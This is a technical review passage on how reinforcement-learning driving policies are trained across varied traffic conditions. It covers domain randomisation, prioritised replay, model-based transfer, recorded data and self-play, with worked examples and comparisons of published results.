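The value of 0.2 is only a starting point. The designer could train policies with $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.2 and 0.5, plus one at a constant typical density and one in dense traffic alone. Each should have the same training budget and enough repetitions to distinguish a real difference from chance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing both ordinary conditions and settings held back from training. For this motorway, the designer should therefore report success, collisions and average speed separately for each density, and include some traffic that is harder than anything in training, for example with drivers who brake later or leave less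 room to merge.

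## Algorithms that choose the training conditions

In the example motorway's mixture, the designer guesses the share $\varepsilon$ of heavy traffic and keeps it fixed throughout training. But a policy may learn most from light traffic at the start of training and from queues near the end. Several algorithms therefore change the distribution during training, depending on how well the policy is doing. The designer then doesn't have to guess $\varepsilon$, but must choose other settings, such as thresholds and step sizes.

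### Widening the range when the policy copes

Automatic domain randomisation starts from a single value of each parameter and widens the range as the policy improves. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced it for a robot hand. The algorithm stores a lower limit $\phi^L$ and an upper limit $\phi^H$ for each parameter and draws training values uniformly between them. In some episodes it sets one parameter exactly to one of its limits, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy does. After $m$ such results, it compares their average $\bar p$ with two thresholds. For an upper limit, the rule is

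$$\phi^H\leftarrow\begin{cases}\phi^H+\Delta & \text{if } \bar p\ge t_H\\ \phi^H-\Delta & \text{if } \bar p\le t_L\\ \phi^H & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lower limits move the opposite way, so good results always widen the range.

On the example motorway, a designer might start the upper limit at 15 vehicles per kilometre, with a step $\Delta$ of 5 and success thresholds of 90% and 70%. If the policy completes 93 of 100 episodes at 15, the limit moves to 20. If it later completes 84 of 100 at 40, the limit stays at 40 until the policy improves.

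The designer still chooses the parameters, the starting values, both thresholds, the step, $m$ and the share of episodes spent on testing limits. $m$ matters because the results are noisy. If the policy's true success rate at a limit is 80%, a test of 20 episodes widens the range about 21% of the time and narrows it about 20% of the time, so the limit moves at random. With 100 episodes, each of these errors occurs in only about 1% of tests.

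A constant step also works badly for traffic, because five more vehicles per kilometre slow traffic far more just above the critical density than in a jam. *DeXtreme* (2022), another robot-hand project, used a separate step for each parameter. It moved a limit outwards after more than 20 consecutive successes and inwards after fewer than 5. Separate steps don't help when the difficulty changes abruptly within one parameter's range. The designer could take smaller steps near the critical density, or step through average speeds instead of densities once traffic is congested.

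Drawing the parameters independently can also produce tests that no policy could pass. If half the tests at 60 vehicles per kilometre start at a speed so high that a collision is unavoidable, the success rate at that density can't exceed 50%, and the algorithm narrows the density range even if the policy handles every plausible case. Drawing only starting speeds that are plausible at the chosen density prevents this.

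The final range depends on what the policy learned, so it can't replace limits derived from the road. A designer can combine the two by letting the algorithm widen the range only up to outer limits, as *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) did for a robot gripper. On the example motorway, those limits would be 0 and 100. If the range stopped growing at 60 but the records reach 85, the designer would know the policy wasn't ready for this road.

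Newer versions still need such choices. The method in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) learns the shape of the distribution, but each parameter's minimum and maximum are set by hand. So is a target reward for each task, which is set below the best performance achieved without randomisation.

### Sampling where behaviour departs from a reference

Active domain randomisation keeps the limits constant and learns where to sample between them. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, run the same policy in a randomised environment and in a reference environment with default settings. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a recorded run which environment it came from. The proposed setting then earns the reward

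$$r=\log D(\tau),$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer, "randomised", for the run $\tau$. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.5, a pure guess, gives −0.69. Settings in which the policy behaves unusually therefore earn more.

Ten or fifteen small networks propose the settings. If $\phi_i$ are the weights of network $i$ and $J(\phi_i)$ is its expected reward, each update is

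$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}J(\phi_j)+\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $k$ measures how similar two networks are. The first term moves the networks towards settings with a high reward. The second pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same thing, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly. The designer also provides the reference environment and the range of every parameter.

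Mehta and colleagues tested active sampling on a simulated moon lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making the task harder. Uniform sampling produced policies that failed with weak engines. Active sampling found the difficult range without being given it, and its policies performed nearly as well as those trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, a range the researchers had picked by hand.

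In an earlier attempt, Mehta and colleagues had let the strength go down to 6. Below about 8, the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, whatever the policy does. The algorithm concentrated on these values and produced degenerate policies. Uniform sampling would have spent about 14% of its episodes on them. Mehta and colleagues point out that they could at least tell from the lopsided sampling which part of the range caused the problem.

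Another difficulty with traffic is that behaviour can differ from the reference without being bad. A policy drives at about 110 km/h in a reference with 10 vehicles per kilometre, but at about 10 km/h in a queue with 90 per kilometre. The discriminator can recognise the queue from the speed alone, even if the policy drives perfectly. The reward for dense traffic would therefore stay high after the policy had mastered it. A designer could reduce this effect by using a reference with a similar density and varying only the drivers' behaviour.

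### Returning to conditions with room to improve

Regret measures the room for improvement directly. If $\pi^*_c$ is the best possible policy for context $c$, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{regret}(\pi,c)=R(\pi^*_c,c)-R(\pi,c).$$

Suppose a policy earns a return of 93 in light traffic, where the best possible is 95, and 45 in dense traffic, where the best possible is 70. In a third condition a collision is unavoidable, and the policy earns 5, which is also the best possible. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, so it is 2, 25 and 0 in the three conditions, and training should concentrate on dense traffic. An algorithm that looked for the lowest return would choose the third condition, where the policy cannot improve.

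The best possible return is rarely known, so practical methods estimate the room for improvement. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use the errors in the policy's own predictions. During training, many methods also learn $V(s)$, an estimate of the future return from state $s$. After each step with reward $r_t$, the prediction error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

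where $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. The score of scenario $i$ is the average size of the accumulated errors over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$S_i=\frac1T\sum_t\left|\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\right|,$$

and $\lambda$ determines how much later errors count.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm either tries a new scenario or replays an old one. It picks the old one with probability

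$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{n-n_i}{\sum_j (n-n_j)}.$$

The highest score has rank 1, $n$ is the number of episodes so far, and $n_i$ is the episode in which scenario $i$ last appeared. The second fraction brings back scenarios that haven't been used for a while, because their scores come from an older version of the policy.

The designer sets $\rho$, the temperature $\beta$, the type of score and how often to replay. With $\rho=0$, four scenarios get 48, 24, 16 and 12% of the replays at a temperature of 1, and 30, 25, 23 and 21% at a temperature of 4, which is much closer to uniform sampling. The original method doesn't guarantee robustness. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified it to guarantee robustness when the policy and the process that selects its scenarios are at equilibrium, but a training run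 may not reach that equilibrium.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two other common estimates of regret in a simulated robot navigation task. One averages only the positive accumulated errors. The other subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the policy has achieved in that scenario. Neither reliably identified scenarios that the policy solved only some of the time, and both gave high scores to many it had already mastered. In the version with several robots, the established methods did no better than uniform sampling.

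Rutherford and colleagues instead score a scenario by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This is 0 if the policy always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and 0.25 at 50%. By default, their method tests the policy on 5,000 random scenarios, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training scenarios from these. It outperformed the older methods in four sets of tasks. The extra tests take simulation time, so in two of the tasks Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates to compensate.

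These scores should be low for traffic in which the policy always fails, since its predictions soon become accurate and its success rate is zero. Traffic that is only sometimes impossible is a bigger problem. Suppose that at 95 vehicles per kilometre, half the episodes start from positions where no policy can avoid a collision, and the policy completes all the others. The policy's regret is zero, but the learnability of this density is 0.25, the highest possible value. If the policy can't tell at the start which kind of episode it is in, its prediction errors also stay large. The algorithm would keep returning to this density without improving the policy. Running a hand-written rule from the same starting positions would help identify the impossible episodes.

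### Replay in recorded traffic

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test on driving. They added prioritised replay to GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of recorded traffic scenes at once, with one policy driving all the controlled vehicles. They compared uniform sampling with seven kinds of score and with four hand-chosen orderings, such as dense scenes first or fast scenes first.

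With 1,000 training scenes, replay reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and in 77% less time, which implies about 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion. With 10,000 scenes, the two best scores saved over 55% of the steps, and with 80,000 scenes the learnability score saved 72%. Updating the scores took only about 1% of the training time, so replay beat uniform sampling at equal compute in these runs. Uniform sampling also reached 99% with 1,000 scenes, so the benefit there was mainly faster training.

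Finding the settings also took computing time. Koprulu and colleagues tried two values each of $\rho$ and $\beta$ for all seven scores, with three runs of a billion steps per combination, or 84 runs in total. A single run with the chosen settings saves about one billion steps. A team using only one type of score would need 12 search runs, so it would recover the computing time after about a dozen trainings. Koprulu and colleagues also chose the settings by their success in test scenes, which slightly favours replay. But nearly all the scores clearly beat uniform sampling, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on exact tuning.

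The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because the dataset leaves out most of each test recording, so the goals in the test scenes were only about one second of driving away. A car can also count as successful after a collision, because collisions don't end the episode. However, Replay also learned faster on the training scenes, which last up to eight seconds.

The type of score affected how dense the training traffic was. Scores based on regret increasingly favoured scenes with more vehicles than average. Learnability favoured scenes with few vehicles, which Koprulu and colleagues explain by the greater effect of a single failure. If one of two vehicles fails, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but if one of twenty fails, it is 0.05. Chance may be part of the reason. If each of $n$ vehicles fails independently 10% of the time, the average score is

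$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)\times 0.09,$$

or 0.045 for two vehicles and 0.086 for twenty. Small scenes would then reach the top because their scores vary more, even though their average is lower. A designer who wants practice in dense traffic should therefore record which densities the algorithm selects.

The best temperatures were 2 and 4, higher than in earlier work. With 1,000 scenes and a temperature of 4, the score-based part of the rule gives the top-ranked scene 0.4% of the replays, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling, and gives the upper half of the ranking 59%. Mild prioritisation was evidently enough. Of the hand-chosen orderings, only the one that put dense scenes first matched replay, and only with 80,000 scenes.

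The policies trained with replay drove less like the recorded drivers than the policy trained with uniform sampling. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, the replay policies scored 0.56 to 0.62 for realism, and the uniform-sampling policy scored 0.67. The largest difference was in the off-road part of the score, where the replay policies scored 0.42 to 0.65 and the uniform-sampling policy scored 0.80. Recorded drivers almost never leave the road, so the lower values suggest that the replay policies left it more often. Koprulu and colleagues note that uniform sampling stays closer to the recorded data, and that changing the selection can't produce realistic driving if the reward doesn't encourage it. A faster rise in success rate is therefore not enough reason for a designer to prefer replay.

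Other recent methods construct scenarios instead of selecting recorded ones, so they could in principle produce denser traffic than any in the recordings. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a teacher algorithm that represents each scenario as a graph and adapts it to the current policy. Koprulu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such methods speed up training in the CARLA simulator, which is a weaker claim than that they produce better driving with the same compute. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises earlier automatic curricula for choosing the layout and vehicle positions but neglecting how other drivers react, and builds its own curriculum from those drivers' behaviour.

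### Predicting which condition to train on next

All these methods train one policy for the whole range. A designer can instead train several policies, each in one condition, and use whichever works best in the current traffic. Training one for every possible inflow would take a lot of computation, so the designer has to choose a few inflows whose policies also work at the others.

Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice one policy at a time. They assume that a policy trained at context $c$ loses performance in proportion to the distance from $c$:

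$$\hat J(c\to c')=J(c)-\theta\,|c-c'|.$$

$J(c)$ is the performance at the training context and $\theta$ is the loss per unit of distance. To estimate $J(c)$ before training there, they use a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts an unknown value from known ones, giving more weight to nearby contexts, and also states how uncertain the prediction is. If $\mu(c)$ is the predicted performance and $\sigma(c)$ the uncertainty, the next training context is the one that maximises

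$$a(c)=\mathbb{E}_{c'}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \mu(c)+\sqrt{b}\,\sigma(c)-\theta|c-c'|-B(c')\big)\Big].$$

$B(c')$ is the best performance that any existing policy achieves at $c'$. The formula averages the expected improvement over all contexts and ignores those where the new policy would be worse. The weight $b$ raises the estimate for contexts where the prediction is uncertain, so that the algorithm tries them.

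This example uses invented numbers and five inflows, from 400 to 2,000 vehicles per hour. The first policy is trained at 1,200 and scores 80 points there. In tests at the other inflows, it scores 66 at 400, 74 at 800, 70 at 1,600 and 50 at 2,000. The assumed loss is 2 points per 100 vehicles per hour.

Before any training, the Gaussian process expects 70 points everywhere, with a standard deviation $s$ of 10. After one result $y$, its prediction for an inflow at distance $d$ is

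$$\mu=70+r\,(y-70),\qquad \sigma=s\sqrt{1-r^2},\qquad r=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}.$$

With $\ell$ = 800 vehicles per hour, $r$ is 0.88 at a distance of 400 and 0.61 at 800. The predictions are 78.8 ± 4.7 points for inflows of 800 and 1,600, and 76.1 ± 8.0 for 400 and 2,000. With $b=1$, the optimistic estimates are 83.5 and 84.0 respectively. The table gives the improvement each candidate would bring under these estimates.

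| Next training inflow | At 400 | At 800 | At 1,200 | At 1,600 | At 2,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 800 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 7.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 34.0 | 8.0 |

The algorithm chooses 2,000. Suppose the new policy earns only 62 points there and 74 at 1,600, and doesn't beat the first policy anywhere else. The actual average improvement is then 3.2 points, not the estimated 8.0. The Gaussian process now gives lower estimates for heavy traffic, so the algorithm next chooses 400, with an estimated gain of 5.9.

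The designer still chooses the context to vary, its limits, the number of policies and the settings of the Gaussian process. The designer also needs a value for the slope $\theta$, which could come from tests of the first policies. Cho and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, the average shortfall from the best possible choice approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

### One policy or several

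Cho and colleagues tested the method on several traffic tasks. In the eco-driving task, policies control the acceleration of some of the vehicles approaching a traffic light and are rewarded for high average speed and low emissions. The inflow varied from 40 to 2,000 vehicles per hour in 50 steps. The table gives average scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each condition.

| Task and varied property | One policy per condition | One policy for all | 15 policies, random choice | 15 policies, model-based choice |
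|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-driving, inflow | 0.406 | 0.223 | 0.508 | 0.536 |
| Eco-driving, share of controlled vehicles | 0.526 | 0.195 | 0.621 | 0.652 |
| Eco-driving, length of green light | 0.385 | 0.423 | 0.472 | 0.493 |
| Traffic signals, inflow | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
| Traffic signals, speed limit | 0.886 | 0.608 | 0.887 | 0.887 |

With varied inflow, the single eco-driving policy scored 0.2229, far below the 0.4061 of the 50 separate policies, even though it received the context as an input. Interference between the conditions may explain the gap, and so may the amount of training. If the single policy trained for as long as each separate one, it had only a fiftieth as much training at each inflow. However, a single policy did better than separate ones in four of the ten traffic tasks.

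The model-based method's 15 policies outperform 50 separate ones because training sometimes fails. If a separate policy trains badly at 800 vehicles per hour, it is still used at that inflow, whereas the model-based method can substitute a better policy from a neighbouring inflow. In two of three repetitions, the method's first policy, trained at a single inflow, already matched both baselines when used at all 50. The separate policies therefore score low partly because training is unreliable, and their low score doesn't mean that each inflow needs its own policy.

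Most of the gain came from having several policies to choose from. Picking the 15 inflows at random raised the score from 0.406 to 0.508, and picking them with a Gaussian process raised it to 0.536. A simpler rule, which assumes the same training performance everywhere, reached 0.530, and the gap between it and the Gaussian process is well within the variation between runs. A designer could start with random or evenly spaced inflows and use the Gaussian process only if each training run takes a great deal of compute.

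A vehicle with several policies also needs a way to switch between them. The scores are for a vehicle that uses the best policy at every inflow, but a vehicle can't easily measure inflow itself. At a traffic light, roadside detectors could supply the measurement. If the measurement fluctuates around the boundary between two policies, the vehicle might keep changing policies, so the designer would need to make it switch to the higher-inflow policy at a higher inflow than it switches back.

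### When distance is a poor guide to transfer

The assumed loss depends only on distance, so it is the same in both directions. Cho and colleagues' results contradict this for traffic signals, where policies trained at a low inflow did worse at a high one. In Zhang, Macke and colleagues' merge study, transfer also worked better from heavy to lighter traffic than the other way round. In the invented example, the policy trained at 2,000 scored 12 points higher at 1,600, although the model predicts a loss of 8. Rescaling the scores for each condition, as Cho and colleagues do, removes some of this difference but not the asymmetry. Using separate slopes for denser and lighter traffic would be a simple improvement.

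The assumption that performance falls steadily with distance from the training density is least accurate near the critical density, which is 20 vehicles per kilometre on the example motorway. Traffic flows freely up to that density and slows sharply beyond it, so a policy trained at 15 might perform almost as well at 20 but much worse at 25. The Gaussian process has a similar weakness, because it assumes that training performance changes smoothly and will smooth out a sudden drop. Training or testing at a few densities just below and above 20 would reveal the drop.

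Measuring the distance between traffic conditions by average speed instead of density would help in congestion. However, 5 and 20 vehicles per kilometre would then count as identical, even though the average gap shrinks from 195 to 45 m. A designer would need both speed and gap, but Cho and colleagues designed their method for only one varying property.

Inflow has a further drawback at traffic lights. A lane that can release 1,800 vehicles per hour on green can pass at most 900 per hour if the light is green half the time. If all the vehicles in the eco-driving task used one such lane, more than half of the 50 inflows would exceed its capacity. The extra vehicles would wait in the queue, so inflows of 1,200 and 2,000 could produce almost the same traffic at the light even though they are far apart in the model.

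Cho and colleagues found that the losses predicted by the linear assumption had a correlation with the actual losses of between 0.3 and 0.5 for many tasks and above 0.6 for eco-driving. At a correlation of 0.6, distance accounts for about 36% of the variation in the losses. That is enough to help choose the next training condition, but a designer still has to test the finished policies at every density where they will be used.

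## Ranges set by recorded driving or by self-play

Automatic domain randomisation and prioritised replay choose among conditions that a designer or a dataset makes available. Some driving policies are trained without a hand-set traffic range. A policy that learns from recorded driving encounters whatever densities and speeds were recorded. In self-play, the policy being trained also drives the surrounding vehicles, so density depends on the number of vehicles on the map and speed depends on how the policy drives them.

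### The range in a recording

Dense traffic makes up a larger share of recorded driving than of the day. Suppose the example motorway spends one hour at 15 vehicles per kilometre and the next at 60. A camera above 500 m of one lane has 7.5 vehicles in view during the first hour and 30 during the second, so 80% of the recorded driving comes from the denser hour. An instrumented car that drives the same 10 km once in each hour takes five and a half minutes at 110 km/h and almost 25 minutes at 24 km/h, so 82% of its data comes from dense traffic. This larger share only helps if someone records during the rush hour, and a daylight dataset such as highD still has no night driving.

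Recordings also contain few mistakes, so a policy can end up in states that no recorded driver was in, even at a familiar density.

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) addressed this problem in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They used camera recordings of a busy stretch of Interstate 80 in California to train a network that predicts how the traffic around a car develops after each action. They then trained the driving policy inside these predictions. The danger is that the policy finds actions for which the network wrongly predicts a good outcome, because no recorded driver did anything similar. Henaff and colleagues therefore repeated each prediction with different parts of the network switched off at random. The predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and to diverge in unfamiliar ones, so their variance $U$ indicates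 how far a state is from the data. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\sum_t \big[C(s_t)+\lambda\,U(s_t)\big],$$

where $C$ is the cost of driving badly, for example too close to another car, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose squeezing into a short gap has a predicted cost of 2 and a variance of 4, while waiting costs 5 with a variance of 0.1. Without the penalty the policy squeezes in. With $\lambda=1$ the totals are 6 and 5.1, so it waits.

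The penalty keeps a policy inside the recorded range but doesn't widen that range. It works for things the policy controls, such as its own speed and following distance, but it can't stop the traffic from becoming denser than any in the recordings. In traffic that dense, every available action may have a high variance, so the penalty provides little basis for choosing among them.

### A field test with 100 cars

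In November 2022, researchers drove 100 cars with traffic-smoothing controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the reinforcement learning behind the test. As on the ring roads, the goal was to damp stop-and-go waves. For training, the researchers recorded the speeds of cars on Interstate 24 and had a simulated lead car repeat them, with the policy driving somewhere behind it. The policy therefore practised on waves with the speeds and durations found on that road, and the researchers did not have to choose a ring length or an inflow.

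Real traffic differs from this set-up in ways that matter for a smoothing policy. A real lead driver can react to the cars behind, which a replayed lead car never does. Drivers in neighbouring lanes also move into the gaps that a smoothing car leaves. If the smoothing car keeps 40 m to the vehicle ahead and a 5 m car moves into the middle of that space, the gap immediately drops to 17.5 m, although traffic density has hardly changed.

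Cameras along the motorway tracked the surrounding vehicles, and the researchers estimated fuel use from their movements. Vehicles following the controlled cars tended to use less fuel. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real drivers, but it is weaker than a simulated comparison because researchers cannot repeat the same morning without the controlled cars, and demand, weather and accidents differ from day to day.

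### How self-play produces density

In self-play, the designer sets the number of vehicles, and the resulting density depends on the map. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they eventually want to use them on a real car. For each episode, their simulator picks a 200 by 200 m area and places 32 vehicles in it at random, at least 15 m apart. About 29 start out driving and the rest are parked.

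If the area contains one crossing of two ordinary two-lane streets, it has about 0.8 km of lanes, and 29 vehicles amount to 36 per kilometre. The largest intersections in Tartu have up to 16 incoming lanes. With eight outgoing lanes and 100 m of each lane inside the area, 29 vehicles amount to 12 per kilometre. The same setting therefore produces densities that differ by a factor of three between places. Because the density depends on the road layout, the policy rarely encounters a large intersection that is as crowded as a small one.

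*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-play simulator that takes only its maps from recordings. The simulator draws the number of vehicles at random from a range that can extend above the number in the recorded scene, so training traffic can be denser than any the recording car encountered. *SHRED* uses the same simulator to train vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together. It adds road users of each type one by one at random positions, rejects any position that would cause a collision, and leaves out a vehicle after 100 failed attempts. On a small map, the actual density can therefore be lower than the density set.

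### How self-play produces speed

Nobody tells the vehicles in the Tartu simulation how fast to drive. They earn 0.25 points for each waypoint they reach, and the waypoints are on average five seconds apart at the speed limit. Driving at the limit therefore earns 0.05 points per second, and driving 20% faster earns 0.06. The reward has no penalty for speeding as such. A collision at speed $v$ costs

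$$C\,(1+0.1v),$$

with a coefficient $C$ between 0 and 1. With $C=1$, a collision costs 2.5 points at 15 m/s, as much as ten waypoints, and it also ends the drive. The policy settles at a speed where the gain from arriving sooner no longer outweighs the added risk.

That speed may differ from the speed at which people drive. In recorded American scenes replayed in the simulator Waymax, the better of Sisask and colleagues' two policies drove 20% further than the recorded drivers, which suggests that it drove faster. A designer who wants a particular range of speeds has to adjust the reward, train the policy and measure the resulting speeds.

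In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, vehicles took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, so the researchers added a friction limit, drawn between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. This caps the speed on a curve with a 30 m radius at between 52 and 70 km/h, depending on the vehicle. Vehicles can't observe their own friction, so they have to leave a margin.

TerraZero and *SHRED* limit speed directly. A vehicle's maximum speed is 20 m/s multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a range of 36 to 108 km/h. The policy observes this factor.

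| System | Vehicles in a scene | Highest speed | Response to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | 32 per 200 m square, plus up to 48 stationary ones | Set by reward and friction | Scaled by 0.9 to 1.1, hidden from the policy |
| Wu and colleagues, TerraZero | Random, can exceed the recording | 10 to 30 m/s | Scaled by 0.5 to 1.5, observed |
| *SHRED*, vehicles | Random positions, up to a set number | 10 to 30 m/s | Scaled by 0.5 to 1.5, observed |
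| *SHRED*, cyclists | Random positions, up to a set number | 7 to 13 m/s | Steering scaled by 0.7 to 1.3, observed |

The policies may get little practice at the maximum speed of 108 km/h (30 m/s). Vehicles in *SHRED* start at no more than 2 m/s. At a typical maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s², reaching 30 m/s takes almost 12 seconds and 180 m of clear road. TerraZero's episodes last 25.6 seconds, and many of its maps are city streets with traffic lights. TerraZero can start vehicles from recorded positions and speeds, which Wu and colleagues recommend for situations such as merging at motorway speed, but they didn't use this option for their reported policies.

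Observation range also limits the policy. By default, TerraZero's vehicles observe others only within 50 m, so near the top of the speed range they can follow moving traffic but can't stop in time for a stationary queue.

### Gigaflow and reward conditioning

Later self-play studies compare their results with those of Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It trained for ten days and accumulated 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or 6.7 million km per hour of training. Its maps are distorted versions of the synthetic towns in CARLA. Vehicles differ in size and in how strongly they respond to steering and acceleration, and traffic lights change at random.

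Its main source of varied behaviour is reward conditioning. At the start of an episode, each vehicle draws its own reward weights and receives them as an input, so a single network learns a whole family of driving styles. If $o$ is the observation and $w$ the vector of weights, the policy is

$$\pi(a\mid o,w),\qquad w\sim p(w).$$

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a smaller policy of this kind, and its reward illustrates the effect. Reaching the goal adds 1 point, and a collision subtracts $\alpha+0.1v$ points, where $v$ is speed in m/s and $\alpha$ is drawn between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a collision subtracts 1 point for a vehicle with $\alpha=0$ and 4 points for one with $\alpha=3$. If forcing a way into a lane raises the chance of reaching the goal by ten percentage points and the chance of a collision by five, the expected reward changes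 by $0.10-0.05=+0.05$ for the first vehicle and $0.10-0.20=-0.10$ for the second, so only the first tries it.

Sisask and colleagues checked whether the vehicles in their own version really end up driving differently. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision coefficient below 0.1, although such vehicles would appear in only 19% of pairs if the coefficients were evenly spread. However, raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 made no visible difference, so a wide range of weights can produce a much narrower range of behaviour.

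Reward conditioning also changes drivers' goals but not their skill. None of the reward weights that Distelzweig and colleagues list makes a driver react a second late or overlook a car. All the drivers run the same network and pursue their goals about equally well.

### Gigaflow's results in other simulators

According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). The surrounding vehicles in that self-play test were copies of the policy, so tests in other simulators are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar drivers.

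| Test | Other vehicles | Gigaflow | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, test routes | Scripted | Driving score 93 | 29 and 30, Sisask and colleagues |
| Waymax | Intelligent Driver Model | 0.43% collisions | 2.20% and 4.32%, Sisask and colleagues |
| nuPlan val14 | Intelligent Driver Model | Score 93.8 | 94.19, Wu and colleagues |

These results are strong for a policy trained only with copies of itself and stationary obstacles. They show that self-play can produce policies that generalise to traffic with at least some other kinds of driver.

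The Waymax and nuPlan results are easy to overrate, though. In the Waymax test, a replay of the recorded human driver collides in 0.61% of scenes, more often than Gigaflow does. The replayed driver can't respond when IDM cars behave differently from the original ones, so its collision rate is probably a poor measure of human safety. The nuPlan scenes are fairly simple. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that PDM, a rule-based planner that stays in its lane and checks for collisions, scores 92.13 on them.

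### The same scenes with different drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues then tested how much a self-play policy depends on the other drivers around it. They trained the policy with PPO and a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They selected the 1,000 scenes with the most interaction, such as crossing paths, near-misses and many nearby vehicles, from a large set of recorded American traffic scenes, and drew another 1,000 at random. In each scene the policy drove one vehicle, and they replaced the drivers of all the others.

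The design suits the question because only the behaviour of the other drivers changes between versions of a scene. Each version starts with the same vehicles in the same positions, and therefore at the same density. The table gives the share of scenes in which the policy caused a collision and the share in which it reached its goal.

| Other drivers | Collisions, interactive scenes | Goal reached, interactive scenes | Collisions, random scenes |
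|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward-conditioned, aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% |
| Reward-conditioned, normal | 3.4% | 88.8% | 1.0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.4% |
| SMART, a network that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward-conditioned, cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% | 2.1% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 9.5% |

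The policy caused 40 collisions in 1,000 interactive scenes when driving among IDM drivers, and 5 when driving among copies of itself. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although it comes from a single trained network.

Surprisingly, cautious drivers in the table caused more trouble than aggressive ones. A policy with a simple reward drives assertively itself, so aggressive traffic probably resembles its training more than a car that hesitates or stops for no obvious reason does. A designer who adds only aggressive drivers to make training harder could miss this problem.

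Some of the increase may come from IDM traffic being harder for all planners. PDM caused collisions in 1.7% of interactive scenes with IDM traffic and 0.9% with PPO traffic. For SMART, used as a planner, the rates were 14.3% and 3.5%. PPO traffic is evidently easier even for these two planners, which never trained with the PPO policy. But the PPO policy's own collision rate rose by a factor of eight, compared with four for SMART and two for PDM, which suggests that unfamiliarity with IDM traffic adds to the difficulty. The comparison with PDM is rough, because PDM reached its goal in less than a third of these scenes and so got into fewer conflicts.

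The replayed recordings are the only traffic here in which every manoeuvre comes from a real person, but they are also the least cooperative, because a replayed car follows its path even if the ego vehicle is in the way. The 21.2% collision rate therefore reflects both unfamiliar human behaviour and the replayed cars' inability to react. It is not the rate to expect on a real road, where human drivers can react.

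### Whether more training closes the gap

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested intermediate versions of the policy during training, up to $10^{11}$ steps. When the policy drove among copies of itself, its collision rate in the interactive scenes stayed near zero. When it drove among IDM drivers, the rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and keeping to the lane, widened the gap.

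A step lasts 0.1 seconds, so $10^{11}$ steps are about 317 years of driving. Gigaflow's 1.6 billion km would take about 6,000 years at an average of 30 km/h. The experiment covers roughly a twentieth of Gigaflow's driving time, so the gap could still close with longer training. But it showed no downward trend over the 317 years, so there is little reason to expect more of the same training to close it.

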